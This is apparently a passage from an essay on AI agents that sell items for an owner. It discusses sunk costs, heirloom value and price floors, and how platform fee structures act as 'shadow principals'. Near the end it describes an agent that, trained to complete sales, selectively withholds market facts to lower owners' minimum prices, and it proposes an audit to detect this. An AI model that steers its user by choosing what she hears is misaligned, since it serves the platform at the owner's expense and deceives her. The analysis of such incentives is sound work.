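### A resale item, an heirloom and an overestimated market

Suppose Maya bought a second bicycle for $85, only to resell it, and told her agent to accept no less than $90. After six weeks, the best offer is $70. Weaver and Frederick mention a study in which people asked more for hockey tickets they could no longer use if they had originally paid more for them. Maya may be making the same error, because the $85 is spent whether or not she sells.

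Here the agent can judge the owner's floor against her own goal, which is to get as much money as possible. If it estimates a 30 percent chance of a later $90 offer and expects $50 otherwise, waiting is worth an average of 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = $62, which is less than the $70 on offer. It should show her this calculation, recommend the sale and ask her to decide, since she may have a cousin who would pay $90. It can accept without asking only if she has told it to use its judgement when her goal and her floor conflict.

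An heirloom is a different case. Maya might want $400 for her grandmother's bicycle, although she would pay only $40 for the same model in a shop. These prices do not conflict, because the shop's bicycle never belonged to her grandmother. Her buying price therefore can't show whether $400 is too high, and evidence about students who lost $3 is of very little help. The agent can still offer facts, which may support a higher price. If collectors pay $900 for that model, the agent should tell Maya before she sells hers for $400.

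The agent can most clearly help when the owner has overestimated the market price. In the earlier example, Maya values her everyday bicycle at $40 but asks $90 because she thinks such bicycles sell for $140. If they really sell for about $70, Weaver and Frederick's model predicts that her floor will fall to $55 once she knows, and she would gladly accept $75.

The agent should not apply the $55 itself. It should send her several recent sales of comparable bicycles, with the prices buyers paid, not the prices sellers advertised, and then ask for her current minimum. If she lowers it, she has corrected her own mistake. If she believes the figures and still wants $90, the agent was wrong about why she wanted that price, and selling at $75 without asking her would have meant giving up something she valued more than the money.

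### Who gains from a lower floor

The company behind the agent may have its own interest in Maya's price. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. They warn that users may be unable to detect this influence and may believe they alone control the agent.

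Suppose the platform charges $5 for each completed sale. As in an earlier example, the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $150, and the agent sells at the midpoint between that limit and the floor it uses. The table compares Maya's floor of $90 with a corrected floor of $60. In the last row, the agent bargains from $90 and drops to $60 only if the buyer's limit is below $90. Maya's gains are averages over all buyers, before the fee.

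| Floor the agent uses | Chance of a sale | Maya's gain if the bicycle is worth $90 | Maya's gain if it is worth $60 | Platform's average fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 67% | $10.00 | $30.00 | $3.33 |
| $60 | 100% | −$7.50 | $22.50 | $5.00 |
| $90, then $60 if needed | 100% | $2.50 | $32.50 | $5.00 |

Correcting the floor to $60 at the start raises the platform's income by half. It makes Maya worse off even if the bicycle is worth only $60 to her, because the higher floor was getting her better prices from buyers who could afford them. Dropping to $60 only as a last resort avoids that problem, but it gains her just $2.50 if the correction is right and costs her $7.50 if it is wrong, while the platform earns its extra fee either way.

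A company that trains its agent to complete more sales may, without intending any harm, teach it to treat high price floors as errors. Arlen and Tontrup note that standard legal rules can work against people whose preferences differ from the average. A standard discount on every owner's floor would do the same to those most attached to their things.

Changing the fee can help, but some alternatives are worse. A 20 percent commission on the amount above Maya's floor rewards the platform for talking her into a lower floor, even though it appears to reward good bargaining. On a $105 sale, it pays the platform $3 if her floor is $90 and $9 if her floor is $60. A fixed listing fee, payable whether or not the bicycle sells, removes the reward for lowering her floor but also gives the platform less reason to look for a buyer.

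The agent's choice of facts also needs checking, because a platform that never overrides an owner can still lower owners' minimum prices by choosing what they hear. An auditor could compare the sales records available to the agent with the ones it mentioned. If owners who set their price too high hear about the market within a day, while owners who set it too low hear nothing, the agent is selecting facts to produce sales.
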